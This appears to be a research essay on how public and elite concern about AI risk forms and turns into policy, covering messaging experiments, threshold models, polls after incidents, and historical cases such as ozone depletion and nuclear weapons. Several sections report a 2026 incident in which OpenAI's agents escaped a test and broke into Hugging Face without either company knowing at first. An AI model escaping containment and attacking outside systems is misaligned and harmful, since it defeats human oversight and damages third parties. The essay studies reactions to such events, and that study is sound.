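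Much shorter messages can also briefly raise concern. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about a harm from AI, such as a deepfake, a harmful chatbot or a chemical weapon. Concern rose after every story. But the researchers asked people about their concern immediately before and after reading, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

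### Everyday harms, extinction and the race with China

Campaigners disagree about whether to try to change how people see AI or to appeal to worries they already have. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* favours everyday worries, partly because of an October 2025 test of 18 messages, in which 1,063 Americans saw random sets of four and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

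This is useful evidence about which leaflet people would pick up, but weaker evidence about which would change their minds. A parent may choose the message about children because she already agrees with it. The message about extinction could be the least popular of the 18 and still persuade more people of something they didn't believe before.

Popular messages may also lead people to demand policies that do little to prevent AI takeover. In the focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A campaign about chatbots and children could produce a good law on that issue but leave companies free to build superintelligence.

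Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that ordinary worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance may instead lead people to worry about losing control of AI. Researchers could test this in a way none of these experiments did, by giving some people messages about jobs and checking several months later whether they were more likely than a control group to support measures against AI takeover.

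Campaigners may be able to use both kinds of message. In July and August 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the polling firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story that starts with jobs and harm to children, moves on to the Hugging Face attack and ends with future catastrophes. The story appealed to men and women on both sides. The attack, an example campaigners didn't have in 2025, may have made the future catastrophes easier to believe. But focus groups are small, and these had no control group, so they can't show how many minds the story would change.

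There is even less experimental evidence about presenting AI as a race with China. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a survey experiment on messages about an arms race. GovAI concluded that anyone warning the public about such a race has to explain the trade-offs between policies. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. But this was an ordinary poll, and voters might answer differently after months of advertisements about Chinese superintelligence.

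The choice of messenger may matter less than campaigners expect. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that a human expert had written the messages, some that an AI had, and some were told nothing about the author. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points and that the labels made no difference. A warning from the head of an AI company, who seems to be speaking against his own interests, might still persuade people more than the same words from a campaigner.

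### Whether bold demands help moderate ones

A campaign for a worldwide halt could make compulsory safety tests look reasonable by comparison, but it could also make everyone who worries about AI look extreme. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested these possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about the climate. Adding a radical group to a movement increased support for its moderate group.

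But the increase came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, not from radical aims. The finding therefore gives little support to the idea that peacefully asking for a halt would help people who ask for safety tests. The experiments also did not test whether violence helps a movement win or how it affects the victims, so they give AI campaigners no good reason to destroy property.

Moderate demands may also weaken bold ones. *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect* compares AI development to people digging for treasure in a cave that will collapse if any of them keeps digging. Moderates suggest helmets and a slower pace, and when a big rock falls, they finally convince the reckless diggers to wear the helmets. The falling rock might have persuaded everyone to leave the cave, but with helmets on, the diggers feel safe enough to stay.

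This argument depends on whether AI development will end in catastrophe even if developers are careful. If careful development is much safer than careless development, as Greenblatt's and Lifland's estimates suggest, safety measures are worth having. The argument also depends on a claim about psychology that researchers could test. They could describe a proposal for safety tests to one group, a proposal for a halt to a second and both to a third, and then ask all three groups what they think of each policy. No one seems to have published such an experiment on AI.

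### What the effects could add up to

These experiments mostly measure how people respond to a single message they are paid to read. Participants in Battiston and colleagues' study had to answer questions about the politician's statement correctly before they could continue, whereas voters can ignore a warning. However, real campaigns can repeat a message for years, and people may take a warning more seriously from a friend than from a survey. Simon (2026) makes a related point about chatbots in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, arguing that changing attitudes in a conversation may be easier than having much influence in the real world.

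The experiments also provide very little evidence about elites. For *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed videos about AI to 2,000 British and American managers. These managers have some power over how their employers use AI, but hardly any over how companies develop it. Grace suggests persuading about ten company leaders, but ten people are too few for a randomised experiment, so campaigners who try this will have to rely on other evidence.

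In a public campaign, how long an effect lasts can matter more than its initial size. Suppose each message adds *e* percentage points of support, and a fraction *r* of the accumulated effect survives until the next message. After many messages, the total approaches *e*/(1 − *r*). If each message adds only two points but 90% of the effect survives each time, the total will eventually approach 20 points, whereas messages that add seven points but fade completely before the next one can never add more than seven. This formula ignores people who can't be persuaded, so the real total would probably be lower.

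Opponents would reduce the effect of a campaign further. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points. The balanced statement, which also gave the other side's case, raised it by 4.0 points, about 40% less. Companies that can afford more advertising than the campaigners might reduce the effect by more than that.

Changing beliefs may not be enough, even if the effects accumulate, because voters who expect extinction are hardly more likely than others to put AI among their top issues. In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters put AI in their top two issues, so campaigns would have to raise that share by 19 points to reach a quarter of voters. Repeating a message that added two points each time would eventually achieve this if 90% of the accumulated effect lasted until the next repetition, but would add only four points in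 total if half lasted. The two-point figure is a guess, because these experiments give no clear estimate of how a warning changes AI's rank against issues like prices or healthcare.

Much smaller effects might matter if people contact their representatives. Suppose a message makes an extra 3% of adults willing to write to Congress, and they follow through as rarely as the people who promised to sign Battiston and colleagues' petitions. Then about 0.2% of adults would write. If the message reached every adult in the United States, that would be more than half a million people, or over 1,000 in an average congressional district. If it reached one adult in ten, a little over 100 people per district would write. A member of Congress would probably notice 1,000 letters about AI, but could easily ignore 100.

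## When attitudes change suddenly, and what incidents have done

People often decide whether to act on a worry partly based on how many others are acting on it. Private worry about AI could therefore grow for years with little visible effect, then produce a sudden public change once a few more people speak up. If opinion works like this, a long period of inaction is weak evidence about how much longer it will last.

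### Thresholds

In a threshold model, each person acts once enough others have acted. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) uses the example of a riot, in which a person's threshold is the number of others she would have to see join before she joined too. Joining is safer in a large riot because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter, so cautious people have higher thresholds than reckless ones.

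Suppose each of 100 people in a square will join a riot once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in, because everyone else needs to see at least two people rioting first. Granovetter notes that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical. He concludes that it is hazardous to infer what individuals want from what a group does.

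Average willingness can also mislead. If every person in the square would join a riot as soon as one other person did, the average threshold would be only 1, but no riot would start because nobody would go first. The crowd in which everyone riots has an average threshold of 49.5.

Granovetter thought the model also applied to strikes, voting and walking out of boring lectures. It could plausibly apply to a scientist deciding whether to sign a letter about AI, or a senator deciding whether to back a bill that the industry strongly opposes.

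Real people are less predictable than this, and Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes a group less sensitive to small differences in its members' thresholds. In the second crowd, for example, one of the two people with threshold 2 might join on a whim after seeing a single rioter, and the other 98 would follow. So society's response to AI is unlikely to depend on one person's willingness to act, though a wide gap in people's thresholds could still stop it from spreading.

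### Views people keep to themselves

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) uses a similar idea to explain why revolutions surprise everyone. He distinguishes the preference a person would express in a secret ballot from the one she expresses in public. Supporting the government in public brings rewards, which grow as more people support it. But hiding her real view makes her uncomfortable, especially if she hates the government. She changes sides when the opposition looks so big that the rewards of joining it and the relief of being honest outweigh what she would lose. This makes the opposition look slightly bigger to the next person.

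In September 1977 a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability. Sixteen months later the Shah had fled. Even the leaders of the revolution had not seen it coming. In December 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini's lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Afterwards, so many hidden grievances were in the open that the revolution seemed easy to explain, and even inevitable. Kuran's *Now out of Never* explains the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989 the same way.

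An AI researcher who calls for a halt risks her reputation and perhaps her job. That is much less than an Iranian dissident risked, but it may be enough to keep her quiet. Suppose each researcher has a threshold, the share of her colleagues she would have to hear calling for a halt before she did so herself. These thresholds form a bell curve, with about two-thirds of researchers within 12 percentage points of the average. Each year researchers become a little more worried, and everyone's threshold falls by five points.

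| Year | Average threshold | Researchers who call for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Fewer than 0.1% |
| 2 | 35% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 30% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 25% | 4% |
| 5 | 20% | Nearly all |

These invented numbers show how a steady rise in private worry can produce an abrupt change in public statements. Someone who extended the trend in public statements from the first four years would expect about 20% of researchers to speak out in year five. But if worry stopped growing after year four, 96% would stay silent indefinitely, despite being only slightly less worried than a group in which everyone spoke out.

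The example supports the expectation that gradual change will be enough, because no one in it needs a new understanding of AI. But the response is hard to plan around, because the fourth year looks much the same whether the fifth brings many public statements or none.

### Whether people underestimate other people's worry

Kuran's account applies to AI only if many people are more worried than they appear to be. The most direct test would be to ask people how worried they are and how worried they think others are. Surveys that have done this for AI risk are hard to find, so most of the evidence comes from related subjects.

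Gallup found that 49% of people in high-income countries see climate change as a very serious threat, but only 20% think that others in their country do. In poorer countries, the gap was never more than five points. *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* (Syropoulos, 2026) reports that Americans also underestimate how much other Americans care about future generations, and suggests that correcting this mistake might lead people to do more about long-term problems.

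*Rethinking pluralistic ignorance* reports that people sometimes err in the other direction, overestimating what others do about the climate. They may also misjudge enthusiasm for AI. In a survey and three laboratory experiments, participants consistently underestimated how positive others felt about AI, which made them less willing to use it themselves. If that is typical, correcting this mistake could make AI more popular.

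The American public can't be hiding much worry, at least about AI in general, because most Americans already tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, and newspapers report this every few weeks. Elites have more reason to hide their views, since an executive who fears her own product or a senator who fears a donor's has something to lose by saying so. After Hinton and Bengio spoke up in 2023, MIRI was surprised by how openly people discussed extinction, which is some evidence that many had been waiting for someone prominent to speak first.

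The 2026 statements by AI staff and leaders give mixed support to the threshold model. About 86% of the people who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by early August did so on or before the day it came out. That doesn't look like a chain reaction, though the organisers may have avoided the need for one by collecting names privately, so that nobody had to go first. September looked more like the riot, with several other company leaders backing Amodei's call for a slowdown within two days. Backing it was fairly safe, though, because none of them had to slow down unless the others did.

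### An experiment with made-up names

Campaigners sometimes hope that once a committed minority reaches a certain size, everyone else will follow. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the researchers paired people at random, showed each pair a picture of a face and asked each person to name it. Partners earned money if they gave the same name and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their partners' choices, but every group soon settled on a single name.

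The researchers then added confederates who always used the same new name, whatever their partners did. In five groups, the confederates made up at most 21% of the group, and by the end an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name. In the other five groups, they made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the other members adopted the new name every time. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

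These results fit well with a simple model in which people choose whichever name would have earned them the most with their recent partners. They count against theories that 10% is enough. But Centola and colleagues do not expect the figure to be 25% everywhere, because in the model it is higher if people remember more past rounds or are attached to the old name.

Naming a face differs from politics in important ways. Nobody cared what the face was called, and participants who gave up the old name lost nothing as long as their partners did the same. A senator who votes to halt AI training imposes large losses on companies and their investors, whether or not her colleagues join her. The experiment also had no opposing committed minority, whereas AI companies can pay for one. And voters mostly talk to people like themselves, so a committed quarter of the population may rarely talk to the rest.

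Commitment is also much rarer than agreement. More than a quarter of voters in The Argument's poll expected AI to drive humanity extinct, but few of them put AI among their top two issues. Even those few are presumably less persistent than the confederates, who never dropped the subject.

The experiment is more relevant to what people feel able to say. Whether staff at an AI company discuss extinction at lunch is largely a matter of convention, and people find it less embarrassing to raise if others do too. A determined minority could plausibly change that convention within one company, but this would not necessarily change what the company builds.

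### What ChatGPT's release changed

Incidents are rough natural experiments, because pollsters ask similar questions before and after them. But other things happen at the same time, and no comparison group lives through the same months without the incident.

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. When Pew surveyed Americans in mid-December, about two weeks later, 38% said they were more concerned than excited about AI, only one point more than in 2021, so the release did not change attitudes much immediately. The share rose to 52% over the next eight months or so, as people tried ChatGPT, read about it and heard warnings from scientists.

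In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat, a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology, was openly hostile to some users, and the press covered it eagerly. An open letter called for a pause in AI training, and Hinton began to speak publicly about the danger. By mid-May, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that more than two-thirds of Americans were concerned about AI's negative effects. The company leaders' one-sentence statement on extinction came out about two weeks later, so it can't have caused that concern, though it may have helped sustain it.

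*AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a post from around this time, argues that scares like Bing Chat had made prominent sceptics take the danger more seriously. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said he had become more concerned, but still thought that language models were not really intelligent. He was more worried that OpenAI and Microsoft had released their models hastily and pushed Google to do the same. His concern had grown a lot, though his view of AI had barely changed. The podcaster Russ Roberts, who reaches an older and more conservative audience, seems to have changed his mind more completely, after a guest calmly explained the risk of extinction to him. The post was not based on a systematic review of public reactions, and we can learn little from these two cases about sceptics who didn't change their minds.

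Governments acted within a year, but much of the US government's response, including Biden's executive order, did not last past the next change of president.

### Mythos and the Hugging Face attack

Two alarms in 2026 had much less effect on public opinion than ChatGPT did. In the spring, Anthropic's Mythos models worried governments because they were so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, and at first neither company knew.

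The best evidence about the first alarm is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of about 1,300 Americans in February and March and again between 16 June and 19 July. More than nine in ten of the second round's respondents had also answered the first. For the second alarm, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) gives the results of polls by Reuters and Ipsos. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) has an earlier figure, from about June, for what appears to be the same question.

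| Alarm | Opinion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | AI's effect on the country over ten years will be negative (Annenberg) | 42% | 39% |
| Mythos | The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 65% | 68% |
| Mythos | Opposed to new data centres in their area (Annenberg) | 49% | 61% |
| Hugging Face | AI is having a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 35% | 36% in August, 39% in September |
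| Hugging Face | AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac) | 55% | 53% |

The only clear change in the Annenberg survey was a 12-point change in attitudes to data centres. The small fall in pessimism and the small rise in support for regulation could both be chance. The survey can't rule out a modest effect of Mythos on support for regulation, but overall pessimism is unlikely to have risen by more than about two points. The survey would have detected a change in how people felt about AI if it had been as large as the one on data centres.

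Many people may not have noticed the alarm, since officials and security specialists can discuss one for weeks without it reaching someone who is worried about the price of petrol. When Annenberg asked how much people had heard about AI, about 45% said a lot or a great deal in the winter and 43% in the summer.

Yet the government did more after the Mythos alarm than after ChatGPT's release. Officials haven't fully explained the June export-control order against Anthropic, so we can't assume that the alarm alone led to it. But they evidently didn't need a jump in public concern before acting.

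The polls after the Hugging Face attack give slightly more support to the expectation that incidents raise concern. The 39% in September was the highest since Reuters and Ipsos began asking the question in March. However, each poll has a margin of error of about three points, so the difference between two polls has a margin of about four, and the whole rise from 35% to 39% could be chance.

If the rise is real, only one of its four points came between about June and the August poll, which was taken after the attack. The other three came between August and September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger and company leaders called for a slowdown. Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. In the September poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed news of the companies' calls.

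So the attack may have affected the public mostly through insiders. Amodei cited it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and for many people his change of mind was bigger news than a break-in at a company they had never heard of. If so, elites' reactions to an incident matter a lot, which would help explain why technical incidents can take weeks to influence polls, if they do at all.

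Other September results may not be effects of the attack. Lange reports that 73% of Americans thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% preferred to stay ahead. But in April, most voters had already told Change Research that they wanted stricter rules even if China took the lead. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported a majority with a negative view. Opinion had not necessarily jumped from 39% in a month, because most Americans had earlier told Ipsos that AI's effect on society was mixed, and ABC's question may not have offered that answer.

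The largest recent rise in pessimism, 11 points in the Quinnipiac University Poll over the year to March 2026, came before either alarm and followed no obvious scare. Bloomberg noted at the time that four technology companies planned to spend a combined $650 billion that year. Things people saw for themselves, such as AI at work and data centres nearby, may have mattered more than any single event.

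Officials and companies reacted to the attack much more than the public did. OpenAI paused training, politicians from both parties expressed alarm, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China, and California sued. More binding measures came more slowly. Lange wrote in late September that federal action had been slight and that the House of Representatives was away until November. By early December, Congress had still passed no new law. It is hard to say how much of the response the attack caused, because the resignation, the slowdown calls and an election campaign came within four months of it.

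### Whether repeated scares build concern or dull it

Krueger expects each alarming event to add to the effect of the last, while Yudkowsky and Soares fear that people get used to such events. If people do get used to them, each event should have less effect than the one before.

American public opinion fits the second view better so far. Concern rose 14 points after ChatGPT, did not measurably rise after Mythos, and rose a few points at most after the Hugging Face attack, although that attack was by far the most alarming of the three. Concern about extinction fell between spring 2023 and the end of 2024. Gallup found that general attitudes to AI improved for two years, then became less favorable in 2026.

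This pattern has other possible explanations. Anyone could try ChatGPT, whereas almost nobody saw the attack. The people who worry most easily were also already worried by the end of 2023, so any further rise had to come from people who are harder to worry. And the pollsters asked different questions. Concern on Pew's measure didn't fall back after 2023, which suggests that the first shock had a lasting effect on people's views.

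Elites have reacted more strongly as the scares have continued. Company leaders signed a one-sentence statement about extinction in 2023 and carried on as before, but in 2026 some of them asked for legal limits on how fast they could work. Elites follow the subject closely enough to see that an AI breaking into a real company is worse than one insulting a Bing user, which may keep them from getting used to such incidents. Stories about AI misbehaving can sound much the same to people who read only headlines.

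People can also take a scare seriously but interpret it through what they already believe. In September, 73% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Someone who blames the attack on a careless company will probably want that company fined or inspected, and has less reason to ask whether anyone could control a more capable system. Two months after AI agents had acted by themselves, more Americans still feared people misusing AI than feared agents doing this. Quinnipiac didn't publish an earlier figure for comparison, so the group that feared agents may well have grown.

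The post on AI scares describes a different kind of resistance. The author's friend, a machine learning expert who used to work at DeepMind, agreed that powerful AI could be dangerous but thought it was about 30 years away, if it ever came, and expected solutions to become clearer nearer the time. A scare could change his mind quite easily, but it would be much less likely to persuade someone who thinks an AI can't have aims at all.

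If AI became a party issue like climate change, as the same post warned it might, scares could convince one side and irritate the other. This hasn't happened yet. In the Annenberg survey, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans, so the gap did not widen. By September, both Bernie Sanders on the left and Steve Bannon on the right were calling for federal action.

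The threshold model makes all of this harder to judge, because public behaviour could stay flat either because people were getting used to scares or because they were quietly approaching the point at which many would speak out together. A campaigner could claim after every disappointing year that a cascade is near, and nobody could prove her wrong. Researchers could help distinguish the two by surveying congressional staff and AI company employees anonymously several times a year, asking how worried they are, what they have said in public and how worried they think their colleagues are. If their private worry rose after each incident while their public statements stayed the same, a sudden change would be more likely. If their private worry rose less each time, or fell, they would be getting used to the incidents.

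## What earlier dangers show about concern and action

Governments have dealt well with some large dangers that got little public attention, and badly with others that most people worried about for decades. In five well-known cases, how much action cost and who had to pay for it explain more of this difference than how worried people were.

| Danger | Who changed their minds | How much, and how quickly | What followed |
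|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | American shoppers, then chemical companies and governments | Modestly, over 13 years | A treaty in 1987 and an almost complete phase-out |
| Year-2000 computer fault | Officials and managers | From neglect to top priority in about three years | Repairs to nearly all critical systems |
| Climate change | Much of the public | Most Americans worried by 1989, with ups and downs since | Treaties and cheaper clean energy, but higher emissions |
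| Nuclear weapons | Scientists, the public and some leaders | Suddenly in 1945, then in waves | No international control, a partial test ban in 1963, cuts from 1987 |
| COVID-19 | Nearly everyone | From mild worry to staying at home within weeks | Lockdowns and enormous public spending |

### Ozone depletion

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reports that Americans soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays. People could easily imagine getting skin cancer, and giving up spray cans was a small sacrifice.

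Public interest then faded. In the early 1980s, estimates of how much of the ozone layer CFCs would destroy fell from 10–15% to 2–4%, and DuPont, the world's largest producer, stopped funding its research on alternatives. According to Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, a poll in the winter of 1987–88, between the treaty's signing and ratification, found that Americans ranked ozone 14th out of 28 environmental problems. Fewer than half expressed serious concern.

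Jehn (2026) gives the public more credit, arguing that citizens worried about their health pushed the leading countries to regulate before a global agreement. Both accounts could be right about different years. Public pressure in the 1970s produced the early bans, and those bans changed what American companies had to lose in the 1980s.

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains how this worked at DuPont. The aerosol ban left American producers with too much capacity, and CFCs became barely profitable. DuPont expected to be better than its rivals at making substitutes, which would sell for five to ten times as much. But few customers would pay that much while they could still buy CFCs. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which made strict American rules look likely. DuPont came out in favour of international limits in September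 1986, after a decade of resisting regulation.

The American government also had selfish reasons to act. Its environmental agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of $3,575 billion, about 170 times the cost, mostly by preventing skin cancer. Even if no other country had joined, the benefits would have been about 65 times the cost. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan for aggressive action, and that September governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC production and use by 1998. They later strengthened this to a full phase-out.

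European governments had urged delay, and Britain in particular was protecting its large producer, Imperial Chemical Industries. The company became much keener on regulation once it saw it could sell substitutes too.

Protecting the ozone layer is probably the best example of gradual change being enough, since it didn't require anyone to stop seeing CFCs as an ordinary industrial product. Congress first restricted the uses of CFCs that were easiest to replace. This encouraged companies to look for substitutes, which made the next restriction cheaper.

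### The year-2000 fault

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. American officials were slow to deal with this. According to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, only 21% of the government's most important systems were ready in May 1997, but 99.9% were ready by December 1999. Congress held more than 100 hearings in four years, and one subcommittee regularly graded each agency's progress, which got the attention of senior managers.

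The American public became less worried about the Y2K computer problem as it heard more about it. Gallup (1999) found that between December 1998 and December 1999, the share of Americans who had heard a great deal about it rose from 39% to 67%, while the share expecting major problems fell from 34% to 7%. This was reasonable if people knew that the repairs were going well. But the share who had stockpiled food and water, or planned to, rose from 26% to 42% over the same period, so stated concern alone would have wrongly suggested that fewer people were taking or planning precautions.

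The United States spent about $100 billion on the Y2K computer problem, and nothing serious went wrong. The U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) concludes that the effort was justified, but notes that foreign countries, including some that had prepared late, had fewer failures than expected. Some experts had predicted that 2–3% of the chips built into machines would fail, at least 2,000 times the 0.001% that later testing suggested. The late starters may have done well because they could copy other countries' repairs, but some of the U.S. spending was probably wasted.

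CBS News' *Poll*, taken soon afterwards, found that 63% of Americans credited the repairs for the lack of trouble, while 32% thought the problem had never been serious. Many years later, YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over, and 57% said there had been too much concern. A successful slowdown of AI could raise similar doubts. The longer nothing went wrong, the more voters would wonder why they were putting up with it.

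Engineers could show a sceptical manager the Year 2000 fault by setting a computer's clock forward, and they knew the exact deadline for fixing it. AI researchers can't yet run a test that shows whether a future system will try to escape human control, and nobody knows how soon they will need one.

### Climate change

In a 1989 Gallup poll, 63% of Americans said they worried a great deal or a fair amount about global warming. In 2016 the figure was 64%, though it had risen and fallen in between. Resources for the Future's *Negotiating Agreements on Global Change* described the subject as a major political issue in the United States and Canada by about 1990. Yet by 2024 the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher than in 1990.

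More than 180 countries signed a framework climate agreement in 1992, but it set no binding limits because the United States resisted them. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol later that year, and it exempted developing countries. According to Sunstein, influential analyses suggested that the United States would lose more than it gained from the protocol even if every country complied.

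European governments were cautious about acting on ozone but pushed for action on the climate, while the United States did the opposite. Differences in what each side expected to pay and gain explain this reversal better than differences in general concern for the environment, since the two disputes were only about ten years apart. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) adds that every country is tempted to leave the expensive cuts to others because it would share in the benefits anyway.

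Decades of concern about climate change led governments to subsidise solar panels and wind turbines until they were cheap enough to compete with coal in much of the world. In 2022 Congress passed the largest climate law in American history, but three years later it cut back much of the law. This example is discouraging for people who expect concern about AI to produce an adequate response by itself, because people have had decades to act on climate change and may not have that long with AI.

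### Nuclear weapons

Hiroshima almost immediately changed how people saw war. In a Gallup poll a year later, 54% of Americans wanted to turn the United Nations into a world government that controlled every country's armed forces, including America's. In June 1946 the American government proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was in place.

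The Soviet Union feared that the plan would preserve the American monopoly and refused to endorse it that December. It tested its own bomb in 1949. Leaders and the public had seen the danger, and many had accepted ideas that would have sounded absurd two years earlier, but that was not enough to make either government rely on the other. AI inspections that worked without trust would remove part of this obstacle, but China could still object, as the Soviet Union did, to a deal that began with the United States ahead.

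The next agreement was much less ambitious. Radioactive fallout from tests alarmed people in the 1950s, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the American and Soviet leaders. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Letters to Congress were at first heavily against it, but after President Kennedy campaigned for it, about 80% of Americans were in favour. The president led public opinion more than he followed it. The treaty still allowed underground tests, so neither superpower had to stop developing its weapons.

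In the early 1980s an American movement demanded that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) reports that nearly a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and that more than 70% of Americans supported the freeze in polls. That autumn voters approved it in nine of the ten states that voted on it, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983. Reagan, who opposed the freeze throughout, won 49 states in 1984, and the freeze never happened.

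The movement may still have influenced later agreements between governments. The historian Wittner gives it considerable credit in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union removed its own. According to History News Network, an American official told a peace activist, with a chuckle, that the idea had come from the protesters' banners. Reagan's government meant the offer to weaken the protests, but in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished this whole class of missiles. Gorbachev had come to power in 1985 wanting to reduce military spending, so the treaty might have happened without the protests.

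*From Catastrophic to Concrete* doubts that AI campaigners could repeat the anti-nuclear movement's success with the public, because nobody has experienced an AI takeover. In 1983, people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions could still remember bombed cities from the Second World War.

### COVID-19

The World Health Organization declared an international emergency over the new coronavirus on 30 January 2020. In Gallup's polling, the share of Americans worried that they or a family member would be exposed to the virus rose from 36% in February to 60% in the first half of March. The share avoiding public places such as shops and restaurants then rose from 30% to 72% in about a week. On 27 March, Congress gave final approval to a $2.2 trillion relief bill that no senator had voted against.

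During the Covid-19 pandemic, most people began staying at home before they were ordered to. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared neighbouring areas with different rules and found that visits to businesses fell by 60%, of which legal restrictions explained only seven percentage points. Private fear can't reduce AI risk in the same way. People could avoid the virus by staying at home, but giving up chatbots would not protect them from a superintelligence that somebody else built.

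In the Covid-19 pandemic, people changed their behaviour very quickly by the standards of politics, but still late for an epidemic that doubled every few days. Researchers at Columbia University estimated that the same measures taken one week earlier would have prevented roughly half of US deaths up to early May 2020.

COVID-19 also shows how much harder it is to get money for a future danger than for a present one. In September 2021, while the pandemic was still going on, the White House proposed spending about $65 billion over a decade to prepare for the next one. That was 3% of the cost of the relief law, and Congress never passed the full plan.

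### From opinion to law

Political scientists have several explanations for why concern sometimes becomes law quickly and sometimes hardly at all. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a law becomes likely when people notice a problem, somebody has a workable proposal, and the political mood is favourable, all at the same time. He called such a moment a policy window. It can close within months, so campaigners need a proposal ready before it opens. Ozone policy in 1986 fits this account well. The ozone hole had attracted attention, diplomats had been discussing limits on CFCs for years, and the largest producer had stopped objecting.

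In December 2026, the problem posed by AI is visible, and at least three bills on AI are before Congress. The politics is less clearly favourable, since President Trump opposes slowing AI down. If the Hugging Face attack created an opportunity to act, Congress had not taken it in the following four months.

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described the "issue-attention cycle". A problem exists for years before the public discovers it and becomes alarmed, but very confident that it can be solved. People then realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Their interest declines, and the problem gets only occasional attention, even if it remains unsolved. Public attention to climate change has followed roughly this pattern more than once.

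Downs also noticed that agencies and laws created during a public alarm usually outlive it. A 1977 American law let regulators restrict substances that might reasonably be expected to harm the ozone layer, without waiting for proof. Regulators still had that power eight years later, when the ozone hole appeared at a time when few people had been thinking about ozone. A modest AI law could be similarly useful if it gave officials powers they might need in a later emergency. Biden's executive order on AI didn't last long enough to do this.

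Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied decades of American policy and found that it usually changes very little but occasionally changes sharply, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. In federal budgets, for example, funding for most programmes hardly changes from year to year, but huge changes are much more common than in a bell curve. Part of their explanation was that politicians have limited attention, so they leave most subjects to a small group of specialists and companies until something forces them to pay attention.

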